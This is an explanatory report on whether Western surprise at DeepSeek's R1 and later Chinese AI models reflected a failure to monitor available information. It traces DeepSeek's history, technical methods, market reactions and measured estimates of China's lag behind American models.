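# Western surprises about Chinese AI progress, and whether they show a monitoring gap

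## What it takes for a surprise to show a monitoring gap

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and the American companies are ahead. Investors and officials have publicly changed their minds about how far ahead they are, most famously in January 2025. On January 20, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had been publishing models and papers for more than a year, released a language model called R1. US technology shares fell a week later, on January 27.

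The Nasdaq index lost 3.1% that day. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, fell just under 17% and lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19%, the US-listed shares of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC more than 15%, and ASML, which supplies TSMC with machines, nearly 8%.

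A monitoring gap is a shortfall in collecting, reading or passing on available information about Chinese AI that leads to a wrong judgment. A Western surprise shows such a gap only if the information was available and someone judged wrongly because they lacked it. A fall in share prices does not establish either condition. Even well-informed people get surprised, because a forecaster who gives events a one-in-five chance, on the best available evidence, will see them happen one time in five without having missed anything.

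### Terms

The frontier is the set of most capable AI models publicly known at a given date. China's lag is the time between an American model first reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. The lag still depends on which version of a model is counted. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace the day after the sell-off, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) put R1 roughly on par with o1, which the American company OpenAI had released in September 2024. R1 was released about four months after o1, but DeepSeek had an initial version only a couple of months after o1 appeared, and counting that version halves the lag.

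Both o1 and R1 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through long intermediate steps before they answer. R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and test it. This matters for monitoring because outsiders can check within days how well an open-weight model performs, but they cannot tell from the parameters what the training cost.

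Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have distilled its models without permission, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) had found no confirmation of this by the time it was published. People have since used the word much more broadly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* criticizes this broader use and proposes "drafting" for all the ways a laboratory gains from following another, as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind the leader. Distillation is then one form of drafting, and the term is more useful in its narrow sense.

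Export controls are the American rules, first imposed in October 2022, that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software, is analysis of public material such as papers, news, company filings and job postings.

### From publication to decision

Four things must happen before information about a Chinese model changes anyone's judgment.

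1. Somebody publishes it. If a company trains a model in secret, no amount of reading will reveal it.
2. Somebody outside notices it, among the many papers and announcements that turn out not to matter.
3. Somebody understands it. This takes the language it is written in and, just as much, the technical knowledge to tell a real advance from an inflated claim.
4. Somebody passes it to the person who decides, in time and in a form that person will believe.

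A language gap is a failure to notice or understand material that was in Chinese. An untranslated interview with a Chinese founder could be an example. Hiring translators would not fix other failures, such as when nobody in a government department opens a technical paper written in English, an analyst writes the right memo at the wrong time, or the analyst's superior prefers another view. All of these failures can lead to the same surprise, so the surprise alone is not enough to identify its cause.

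*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that the release of DeepSeek's R1 drew immediate attention in machine-learning circles, while wider public attention peaked on 27 January. The study takes the date of that peak from app-store rankings, share prices and press coverage, so its Bluesky data are not independent evidence for it. In the sell-off that followed the release, share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and third-party analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Investors therefore acted four to seven days after specialists noticed the model. A language gap cannot explain that delay, because DeepSeek had described R1 in an English-language paper. The delay looks like the ordinary time a technical result takes to travel from people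 who can read it to people who trade on it. Whether investors could have seen R1 coming in the year before is a separate and more important question.

### What people got wrong

"Surprise" covers at least three errors, and they call for different cures.

The simplest cause of surprise is not knowing a fact. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes DeepSeek as "a Chinese company most people had never heard of", and those people could hardly have formed a view of its prospects. Wider reading can prevent this if the fact was public.

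An analyst can also know the company well and misjudge the level of Chinese capability. Someone who had followed every DeepSeek release might still have expected, in late 2024, that a Chinese match for o1 would take a year or so. Past experience supported that estimate, since Chinese companies had needed far longer to catch up with American models in earlier years, as Sheehan points out. More reading would have helped only if the available material contained signs that the pace was about to change.

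The remaining error is to know a fact but misjudge what it means, and much of the sell-off looks like this kind of error. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for less than $6 million on about 2,000 chips, when Meta had used more than 16,000 for its latest system. Winter-Levy cautioned that the cost figure almost certainly left out the data centres, the purchase of the chips and the salaries of a large technical team. Even if the claim was accurate, it did not settle what Nvidia was worth. Cheaper training means fewer chip sales if demand for AI stays constant, but chipmakers may sell more than before if cheaper AI brings in many more users. An investor who knew all these numbers on 20 January would still have had to judge which outcome was more likely, and could not have found the answer in a Chinese-language source.

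The pattern of losses fits this reading. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that losses were concentrated among companies that supply computing power, with the main semiconductor index down 9.1%. It cites market commentary that attributed part of the fall to the efficiency claims rather than the model's abilities. When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 without any comparable claim, Nvidia lost 4.6%. Two cases are weak evidence, and other news was moving prices in both periods, as the paper warns. Still, if capability alone had frightened investors in January 2025, there would have been less reason to expect such heavy losses among chip sellers.

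The same thing happened in the argument over export controls. In *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of comments by fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Rush Doshi describes two camps. The "downplayers" held that DeepSeek had relied on a covert supply of advanced chips that it could not admit to, so the controls were still effective. The "hypers" held that DeepSeek had got round the controls by ingenuity, by acquiring chips anyway, or both, so the controls were a mistake. Both camps were looking at the same model. They disagreed partly over interpretation and partly over how DeepSeek had got its chips. Readers could not have settled the second question, because DeepSeek had not disclosed the answer.

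A misunderstanding of American policy could also explain the surprise at DeepSeek, and correcting it required no Chinese source. American rules began to have a real effect only in October 2023, and DeepSeek acquired most of the chips it used while the sales were still legal, according to Winter-Levy. Anyone who thought the controls had been severely restricting Chinese laboratories since 2022 would have expected too little of DeepSeek.

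### Who was surprised

Investors left the clearest record of surprise, because prices are recorded with dates. The reasons for price changes, however, have to come from commentary written afterwards. Investors' money also depended on future demand for chips, not directly on how good Chinese models were.

AI laboratories employ people who read technical papers for a living and can test an open-weight model themselves, so a simple failure to notice would be hard to explain. But it is hard to infer what the laboratories knew from what they did. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* presents OpenAI's release of a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January as a response to R1. Yet three days earlier, Sheehan was already waiting for o3, the larger model in the same family, because of early reports about its performance. The release date is therefore weak evidence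 of whether OpenAI was caught unprepared. Laboratories also have commercial and political reasons to describe a rival's success in a particular way.

Scientists outside the big companies reacted differently again. On the Monday of the sell-off, Sebastian Mallaby, one of the fellows Froman consulted, had dinner with machine-learning researchers, mostly from universities and start-ups, and found them excited. They had ideas they could not afford to test, and a cheaper way of training models might let them compete again. This is only one anecdote, but it is a reason not to treat "the West" as having a single reaction.

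Officials and intelligence analysts depend most on the last step, because ministers and senators seldom read papers on model training. Analysts may have understood DeepSeek well but failed to get officials' attention, or they may have got it and been wrong. Much of what they write is classified, so a politician's surprise is weak evidence about what an agency knew. Expressing surprise can also be a way to call for action. Some of President Trump's advisers called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that prompted a burst of American spending, and people who use that phrase usually want something done.

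The last audience is the small field of researchers who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. They draw up plans for slowing AI down, and China's lag is one of the inputs.

### Why the distance matters

The most prominent such plan comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. If the democracies act by themselves, pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", as Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI quotes the essay. If American companies slow down by more than that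 lead, Chinese projects pull ahead.

Under the rule, an error in estimating the lead becomes an equal error in the permitted slowdown. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and added that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. If the true figure is six and American companies delay their progress by nine, they end up three months behind. If it is nine and they delay by six, they keep the lead but lose three months of safety work that they could have done without falling behind. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but even one year is longer than Sacks's upper figure. He therefore wants to widen the lead through tighter limits on chip sales and a crackdown on smuggling, which he believes could add to it over three to five years, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). His follow-up essay,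 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds legal speed limits to the plan and keeps the condition that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

A precise estimate of the American lead matters less to people at either end of the debate. Trump opposes any slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and someone with that view will refuse one whether the lead is three months or thirty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary, and moving the estimate by a few months would not change that conclusion. An error of three months could decide the policy for people in between, who would slow down alone but only to a limited extent.

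Several writers deny that each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a month. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical in which learning from American models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese laboratories. If American companies then held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of newer models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose estimating how the gap would change if America slowed down, instead of measuring today's lag. To do this, they separate what Chinese laboratories produce from domestic chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*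 that the real American advantage is computing power, at about nine times China's.

These are good objections to the month-for-month arithmetic, but they make knowledge of China no less necessary, and if anything more so. Anyone can test a released Chinese model and estimate its lag. Predicting how that lag would respond to an American slowdown requires knowing how many chips Chinese companies hold, where they got them, and how much of their training draws on American models. Companies have good reason to keep this information secret. Estimates of computing power already differ widely, with Parrack giving a ratio of nine to one and 80,000 Hours roughly sixteen to one.

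It is also uncertain whether better numbers would be used. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She infers from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", but this rests on a handful of conversations. She also writes that many people are "still living in the DeepSeek shock", and makes an observation that is easier to check, that people have kept saying China is catching up or winning even though evaluations over the past year have kept placing Chinese models behind American ones.

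There are three competing explanations for that shock and the smaller ones since. The first is that too few people in the West were reading Chinese sources, so they missed what Chinese companies and researchers were saying openly. The second is that the important facts were available in English, but the institutions that needed them failed to use them. The third is that forecasts of Chinese progress were roughly right, but the reaction to that progress was mistaken.

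## What was known about DeepSeek before January 2025, and who knew it

DeepSeek wrote its technical papers in English, so people who didn't know Chinese could read them from the start. But for a long time, Chinese sources had more information about the company, including who funded it, how many chips it had and what its founder wanted. A shortage of people who read Chinese could explain why outsiders knew little about the company, but not why they misjudged its technology.

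### The hedge fund and its chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to make trading decisions. The fund's co-founder Liang Wenfeng began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, according to Fortune (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The fund's computing ambitions were public in China. The encyclopedia entry *High Flyer* lists a Chinese press article from 29 January 2021 about Firefly II, the fund's new supercomputer, whose headline compares the machine to 760,000 ordinary computers. High-Flyer was also in the English-language news that year, but for its trading. In December 2021, Bloomberg reported that the fund had apologized for a loss.

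The number of chips was published in Chinese in May 2023, when Liang gave an interview to Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business news outlet 36Kr. Yu (2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that Firefly II had cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Yu also cited a Chinese press estimate that no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 such processors, and noted a common belief that training a large model from scratch took at least 10,000 A100s. Someone who read Chinese could therefore have worked out then that a hedge fund was one of a handful of Chinese companies equipped to build a serious language model.

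Liang also told Yu that he had built the cluster mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do, and that a few cards would have been enough if High-Flyer had only wanted to trade. His explanation was useful because trading was the obvious reason for a hedge fund to own a supercomputer. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* still describes the fund's supercomputers as intended for analyzing financial data.

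The chip count was available in English by August 2024. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a technical paper by the cluster's engineers, describes 10,000 A100s in a version that plugs into standard servers. It reports 80% of the performance of Nvidia's DGX-A100 system for less than 60% of the power and about half the construction cost. The paper is about network design and data storage, so few people outside that specialty had a reason to read it. It also does not establish how many newer chips DeepSeek had, which outsiders still dispute.

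### A company that announced its intentions

High-Flyer said in April 2023 that it would build large models, and in May it named the new organization DeepSeek. ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter on Chinese technology, dates the company's founding to July. Liang told Yu that the goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He planned to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, while doing original research, and to publish most of the results. He was recruiting mainly recent graduates because he thought ability and curiosity mattered more than experience.

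Other Chinese profiles from 2023 described DeepSeek's pursuit of general intelligence and even the size of its new office, about 1,950 square metres. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that such details might have shown close observers that DeepSeek was more than a hedge fund's side project. That seems fair, but in 2023 the evidence consisted of money, chips and stated ambition, all of which several other Chinese companies also had. An analyst who had read every profile would have had good reason to put DeepSeek on a watch list, but much less reason to expect it to outperform the others.

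English readers could learn about DeepSeek more than a year before January 2025. The company began posting about its research on X and YouTube in October 2023, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, began listing its work that December, according to an opinion piece by the investment consultant Angelo Calvello in Institutional Investor.

### DeepSeek-V2 and the price war

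DeepSeek released V2, the model that made the company's name among specialists, on 6 May 2024. Patel and Nishball (2024), of the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* on 7 May that the release had happened the day before. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an analysis by Mok published by Stanford, gives June, which cannot be right.

V2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in a conventional model every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into smaller networks, called experts, and routes each token to only a few of them. V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for any one token, choosing six of more than 160 experts. Computation depends mostly on the parameters in use, so running V2 takes less of it than the model's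 size suggests. DeepSeek's version uses smaller, more specialized experts than earlier designs. It also sends every token through some shared experts, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge.

The other main invention in V2, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. When a model generates text, it normally stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token. The key is used to determine how relevant the token is, and the value carries the information to be used. The memory these take up grows with the length of the text and limits how many users one chip can serve. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version instead. If *h* is the list of numbers representing a token, the model stores a much shorter list, *c* = *Ah*, from which it can recover the key as *Bc* and the value as *Dc*. *A*, *B* and *D* are tables of numbers learned in training. The model also stores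 a small extra key that records the token's position. According to the second Waves interview with Liang, this cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount.

Within a week of the paper's publication, Patel and Nishball noted that V2 performed better than Meta's Llama 3 70B, an American open-weight model, and had needed about a fifth of the training computation. They also checked whether DeepSeek could make money at its very low prices. DeepSeek claimed that an eight-chip server could generate more than 50,000 tokens a second, which would bring in $50.40 an hour at its advertised price. Such a server cost about $15 an hour in China. That left plenty of room for profit even if the server was never fully busy, so a subsidy was not needed to explain the prices.

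On 13 May 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his AI research newsletter that the details of the DeepSeek-V2 paper showed a team that deeply understood the infrastructure for training ambitious models, and that China had many talented teams despite the export controls (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 372*). V2's efficiency was a more important sign than its small advantage in ability. V2 scored 43.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 42.2% for Llama 3 70B.

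In China, V2 started a price war. DeepSeek charged as little as 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model. Five days later, the start-up Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also cut their prices.

### The second interview and its translation

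Liang discussed the price war in his second interview with Waves. The Chinese original is timestamped 17 July 2024, and Mok and a later translation published by MR Online also give July. A ChinaTalk article from January 2025 dated the interview to November 2024, probably confusing it with ChinaTalk's own English translation, which appeared on 27 November and correctly said the interview had run "this past July".

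Liang said that he had set V2's price slightly above cost, which matched what Patel and Nishball had worked out ten weeks earlier. He also said several things that were not in the V2 paper. DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, because its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of funds, and it would keep releasing its models openly. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad to join it, and the idea for the new attention method had come from a young researcher's own interest.

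He was also frank about China's weaknesses. He estimated that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and perhaps twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, making four times as much for the same result. A careful reader of the interview could have taken this as evidence that China was well behind, or as a list of problems that a capable team was already working on.

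It also relied on American opinion to explain why V2 mattered. Yu cited SemiAnalysis, Clark and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee who had applied V2's training setup to his own models. The English originals were a better source for these opinions, because some of the meaning changed when they were translated into Chinese and back. Clark had joked that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" who understood CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult programming software. ChinaTalk's English translation of the Chinese called them a group of "unfathomable geniuses" and didn't mention CUDA.

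English readers waited about 19 weeks for a translation. Until then they had the V2 paper, the prices and expert assessments of both, but not Liang's account of his strategy. When the translation appeared, two months before the sell-off, ChinaTalk introduced DeepSeek as "the Chinese AI lab to watch". It published another article on the company on 9 December. The translation reached at least some readers outside the specialist field. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), a blog post from 31 December, discusses the translation, and its title suggests some doubt.

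### The R1 preview and the V3 report

By the time of the translation, DeepSeek had already shown that it could build a reasoning model by releasing R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1, in November 2024. ChinaTalk reported that DeepSeek's latest model had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests. This was the clearest public warning of what would happen in January, and it was available in English.

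In December, DeepSeek released V3, a larger general-purpose model, and described it in English in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and keeps the two main inventions from V2. Most of the new work went into training a model of this size on limited hardware.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may send too many tokens to a few experts and leave others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek found a way to rely much less on this penalty. For each token, the router gives expert *i* a score *s*ᵢ for how well it suits the token. It then chooses the experts with the highest values of *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ is an adjustment that falls slightly when the expert is overloaded and rises when it is underused. The original scores alone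 determine how much each chosen expert contributes to the result, so balancing the load interferes less with what the model learns.

DeepSeek also trained V3 with low-precision arithmetic, which represents numbers with 8 bits instead of the more common 16. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster and saves memory, but it also rounds numbers more coarsely, and the errors can build up and spoil the training. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, DeepSeek used 8 bits for the calculations but kept the stored parameters at higher precision. DeepSeek said it was the first to show that the method worked on an extremely large model. It also kept chips calculating while data moved between them, which hid most of the communication delay. These savings were especially valuable on the H800, the slower version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

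A technically trained reader could check whether the claimed amount of computing was plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Stratechery puts the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips at 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, at which training would take under ten days. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, or about 54 days. The chips therefore needed to run at less than a fifth of their peak speed, which is plausible. The same report contained the $5.6 million cost figure that alarmed investors a month later.

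DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis later pointed out that GPT-4o dated from May 2024, and said it was unsurprising that someone could match it with less computing power after that much time. On this view, V3 was impressive but continued a familiar trend.

The part of the report most useful for anticipating R1 was its account of the final stage of training. DeepSeek said it had used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, distilling its own stronger reasoning model into a general-purpose one. A reader in December could have learned from this that R1 existed, that DeepSeek considered it good enough to teach another model, and that the company had a strong general model to build on. Readers could not yet know how good the finished R1 would be or when it would come out.

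### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It trained the model mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Scoring is easy when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against a set of tests, and nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

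DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization, which also appears in the V3 report. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt is judged against the others by the formula

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, with two correct attempts scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

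On 26 January, Chinese researchers and investors discussed R1 at a closed meeting, and ChinaTalk translated the discussion two days later. They argued that reasoning models were easier to catch up on because the underlying architecture had hardly changed, and that reinforcement learning worked well on problems with standard answers. If they were right, a laboratory that already had a good general model, as DeepSeek did by December, needed relatively little to turn it into a reasoning model. That would help explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 so quickly. But the participants were explaining R1 after its release, and they do not appear to have made the same argument publicly beforehand. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek had rarely come up in China's AI community before December.

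Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) describe R1 in *DeepSeek Debrief* as the first publicly released model to match OpenAI's reasoning behaviour. That was new on 20 January, and nobody could have established it for certain from earlier reading.

The market fell a week later, on 27 January, and Nvidia's shares lost 17%. They rose by about 9% the next day, according to Mok, recovering a little under half of the loss. Investors had no new information by then about how R1 worked, so some of them had probably changed their minds about what it meant for chip sales.

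### Who had noticed

Specialists noticed DeepSeek first, but other people also learned of it. Clark, a founder of a leading American laboratory, had studied V2 within a week of its release, as his newsletter shows. Programmers were discussing DeepSeek's coding models on Reddit, where one user wrote in June 2024 that they had used the models almost since their release.

The financial press covered DeepSeek at about the same time. On 9 June 2024 the Financial Times ran an article headlined "The Chinese quant fund-turned-AI pioneer". Calvello quotes Carr telling the newspaper that V2's unusual design let it perform similarly to models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic at lower cost. He also quotes a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke, which said the developers of another DeepSeek model, Coder V2, claimed to have beaten competitors at a fraction of the cost despite American restrictions on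 chips. Investors who read either piece had therefore seen the main elements of the January story about seven months early, although DeepSeek did not yet have a model that could rival o1.

Some people in the American government had also noticed DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief refers to reports that Pentagon employees were using its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. This evidence is second-hand and gives little indication of what those employees concluded. They may have been analysts assessing a foreign model or office workers trying out a free tool. In either case, their use of the chatbot would not by itself mean that a senior official received an assessment.

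Calvello overstates the case in concluding that R1 "should not have caught anybody off guard" because DeepSeek had published more than ten papers beforehand. Early observers had recognized an efficient and inventive company, but the coverage from May and June 2024 contains no prediction that it would match OpenAI's best reasoning model by January. OpenAI had not yet released o1 when that coverage appeared. Calvello's argument is much stronger from November onwards, because the preview had shown what DeepSeek could do.

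### Who said they had not

According to The Cipher Brief, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them, and many leading American AI developers were surprised too. The article doesn't name the officials. A New York Times podcast episode was titled "How DeepSeek Caught Us All Off Guard".

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI, said of China's ability to produce breakthroughs at the frontier that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong" (Gordon, 2025, *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*). Ding follows Chinese AI professionally and reads Chinese, so his error can't easily be explained by ignorance of DeepSeek or the language barrier. He seems to have misjudged how much progress the available evidence indicated. In retrospect, he told Gordon, the gap had visibly begun to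 close in autumn 2024, especially among open-weight models.

Gordon also writes that few long-term observers of China's economy were surprised, because they had watched Chinese companies catch up in solar panels, electric cars and other industries. They were right to expect Chinese AI companies to gain ground, but without a date, that expectation would have been little help to someone deciding in December 2024 whether a Chinese model comparable to o1 was one month away or twelve.

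### What an English reader could have had

The dates in the last column are the earliest that the evidence above supports. Some items may have reached English readers sooner.

| Item | Original language and place | Main audience at first | Available to someone reading only English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's Firefly II supercomputer and its roughly 10,000 chips | Chinese; press report on the supercomputer in January 2021, chip count in Waves in May 2023 | Chinese investors and technology readers | Yes, from August 2024, in a technical paper |
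| Founding of DeepSeek | Chinese; company announcements in April and May 2023 | Chinese AI industry | Yes, from October 2023, through DeepSeek's own posts |
| Liang's first interview | Chinese; Waves, 23 May 2023 | Chinese technology and business readers | In outline, from 27 November 2024 |
| V2 and its paper | English; published online, May 2024 | AI researchers and programmers | Yes, from 7 May 2024 at the latest |
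| V2's low price and the price war | Price published by DeepSeek, May 2024; price war reported in Chinese | Software developers and Chinese AI companies | Price from 7 May 2024; account of the price war from 27 November 2024 |
| Liang's second interview | Chinese; Waves, 17 July 2024 | Chinese technology and business readers | Yes, from 27 November 2024, in ChinaTalk |
| R1 preview | DeepSeek release, November 2024 | AI specialists | Yes, from November 2024 |
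| V3 report, including its references to R1 | English; published online, December 2024 | AI researchers | Yes, from December 2024 |
| R1 and its paper | English; published online, 20 January 2025 | AI researchers, then the general public | Yes, from 20 January 2025 |
| Fall in technology shares | English-language financial news, 27 January 2025 | Investors and the general public | Yes, from 27 January 2025 |

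## How far behind China was said to be, and how far behind it measured

Whether anyone misjudged Chinese progress depends on how far behind China really was. Public estimates have ranged from no gap to three years or more. Most attempts to measure the gap since 2023 have put it between four and eight months, but they use different tests and count the months differently.

### How to compute a lag

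Epoch AI, a research institute, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To measure China's lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best score of any Chinese model released by then and calculates how long ago an American model first beat it by more than one point. It repeats this for every day since 2023 on which both countries have a score.

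R1's measured lag depends on which American model the count starts from. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and scores 139.33. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released on 12 September 2024, scores 136.44, and the full version of o1, released on 17 December, scores 142.28. The lag is 34 days counting from o1, the first American model to score higher than R1, or 130 days counting from o1-mini, the last leading American model that R1 beat. Epoch puts the shortest lag since 2023 at four months, which fits the longer count. If American capability had risen steadily between o1-mini and o1, it would have reached R1's level around the end of October, about 82 days before R1's release.

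Sheehan and Winter-Levy also counted their four months from September, but OpenAI had released only a preview of o1 by then. The preview scores 135.25, about four points below R1.

The scores are estimates. The American frontier has recently risen by about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month, so a two-point error in a model's score changes its lag by 1.6 months. Epoch's range for R1 is 136.87 to 141.20, or about three and a half months of American progress. Different versions of a model add to the uncertainty. Epoch's table gives the same score, 136.51, for DeepSeek's original V3 and its March 2025 update.

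The lag also depends on the date. It falls when a Chinese company releases a better model, then grows daily until the next one. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scores 145.26. The last leading American model at or below that level was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March, so the lag was four months. By December, American companies had moved well past that level and no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3 from April, so the lag had grown to almost nine months. Estimates of four months in July and nine months in December could therefore both have been right.

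### What the measurements found

According to Epoch, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months for China's best models.

Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service or its partners. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind. Epoch found this gap to be very similar to the one between China and the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The two comparisons differ slightly because of exceptions such as Alibaba's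 Qwen3-Max, a closed model with one of the highest Chinese scores of 2025.

A four-month gap doesn't seem to match an 8-point gap. At 15 points a year, 8 points would take more than six months, and OpenAI took about eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The mismatch probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. A large American advance widens the gap in points at once, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

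The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, arrived at a longer lag. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

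1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts capability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. To express the lag in months, CAISI looked for an American model at V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

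DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so these tests could show little difference between them. V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, 46% to 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and 32% to 71% on a set of cybersecurity challenges.

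PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so outsiders can't check those results. The two tests may have made up 30% of the overall result. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and the tests within each area equally. If it weighted the nine tests in this comparison that way, ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted for 20%, and PortBench, one of two software engineering tests, counted for 10%. But private tests are also harder to game, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. CAISI says it committed to its tests before it had the results, and V4 Pro's largest shortfall was on the cybersecurity challenges, which CAISI does not count among its private tests.

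The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises a different objection, that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. This dispute is mainly about the trend, and CAISI could be wrong about that but right that V4 Pro was eight months behind.

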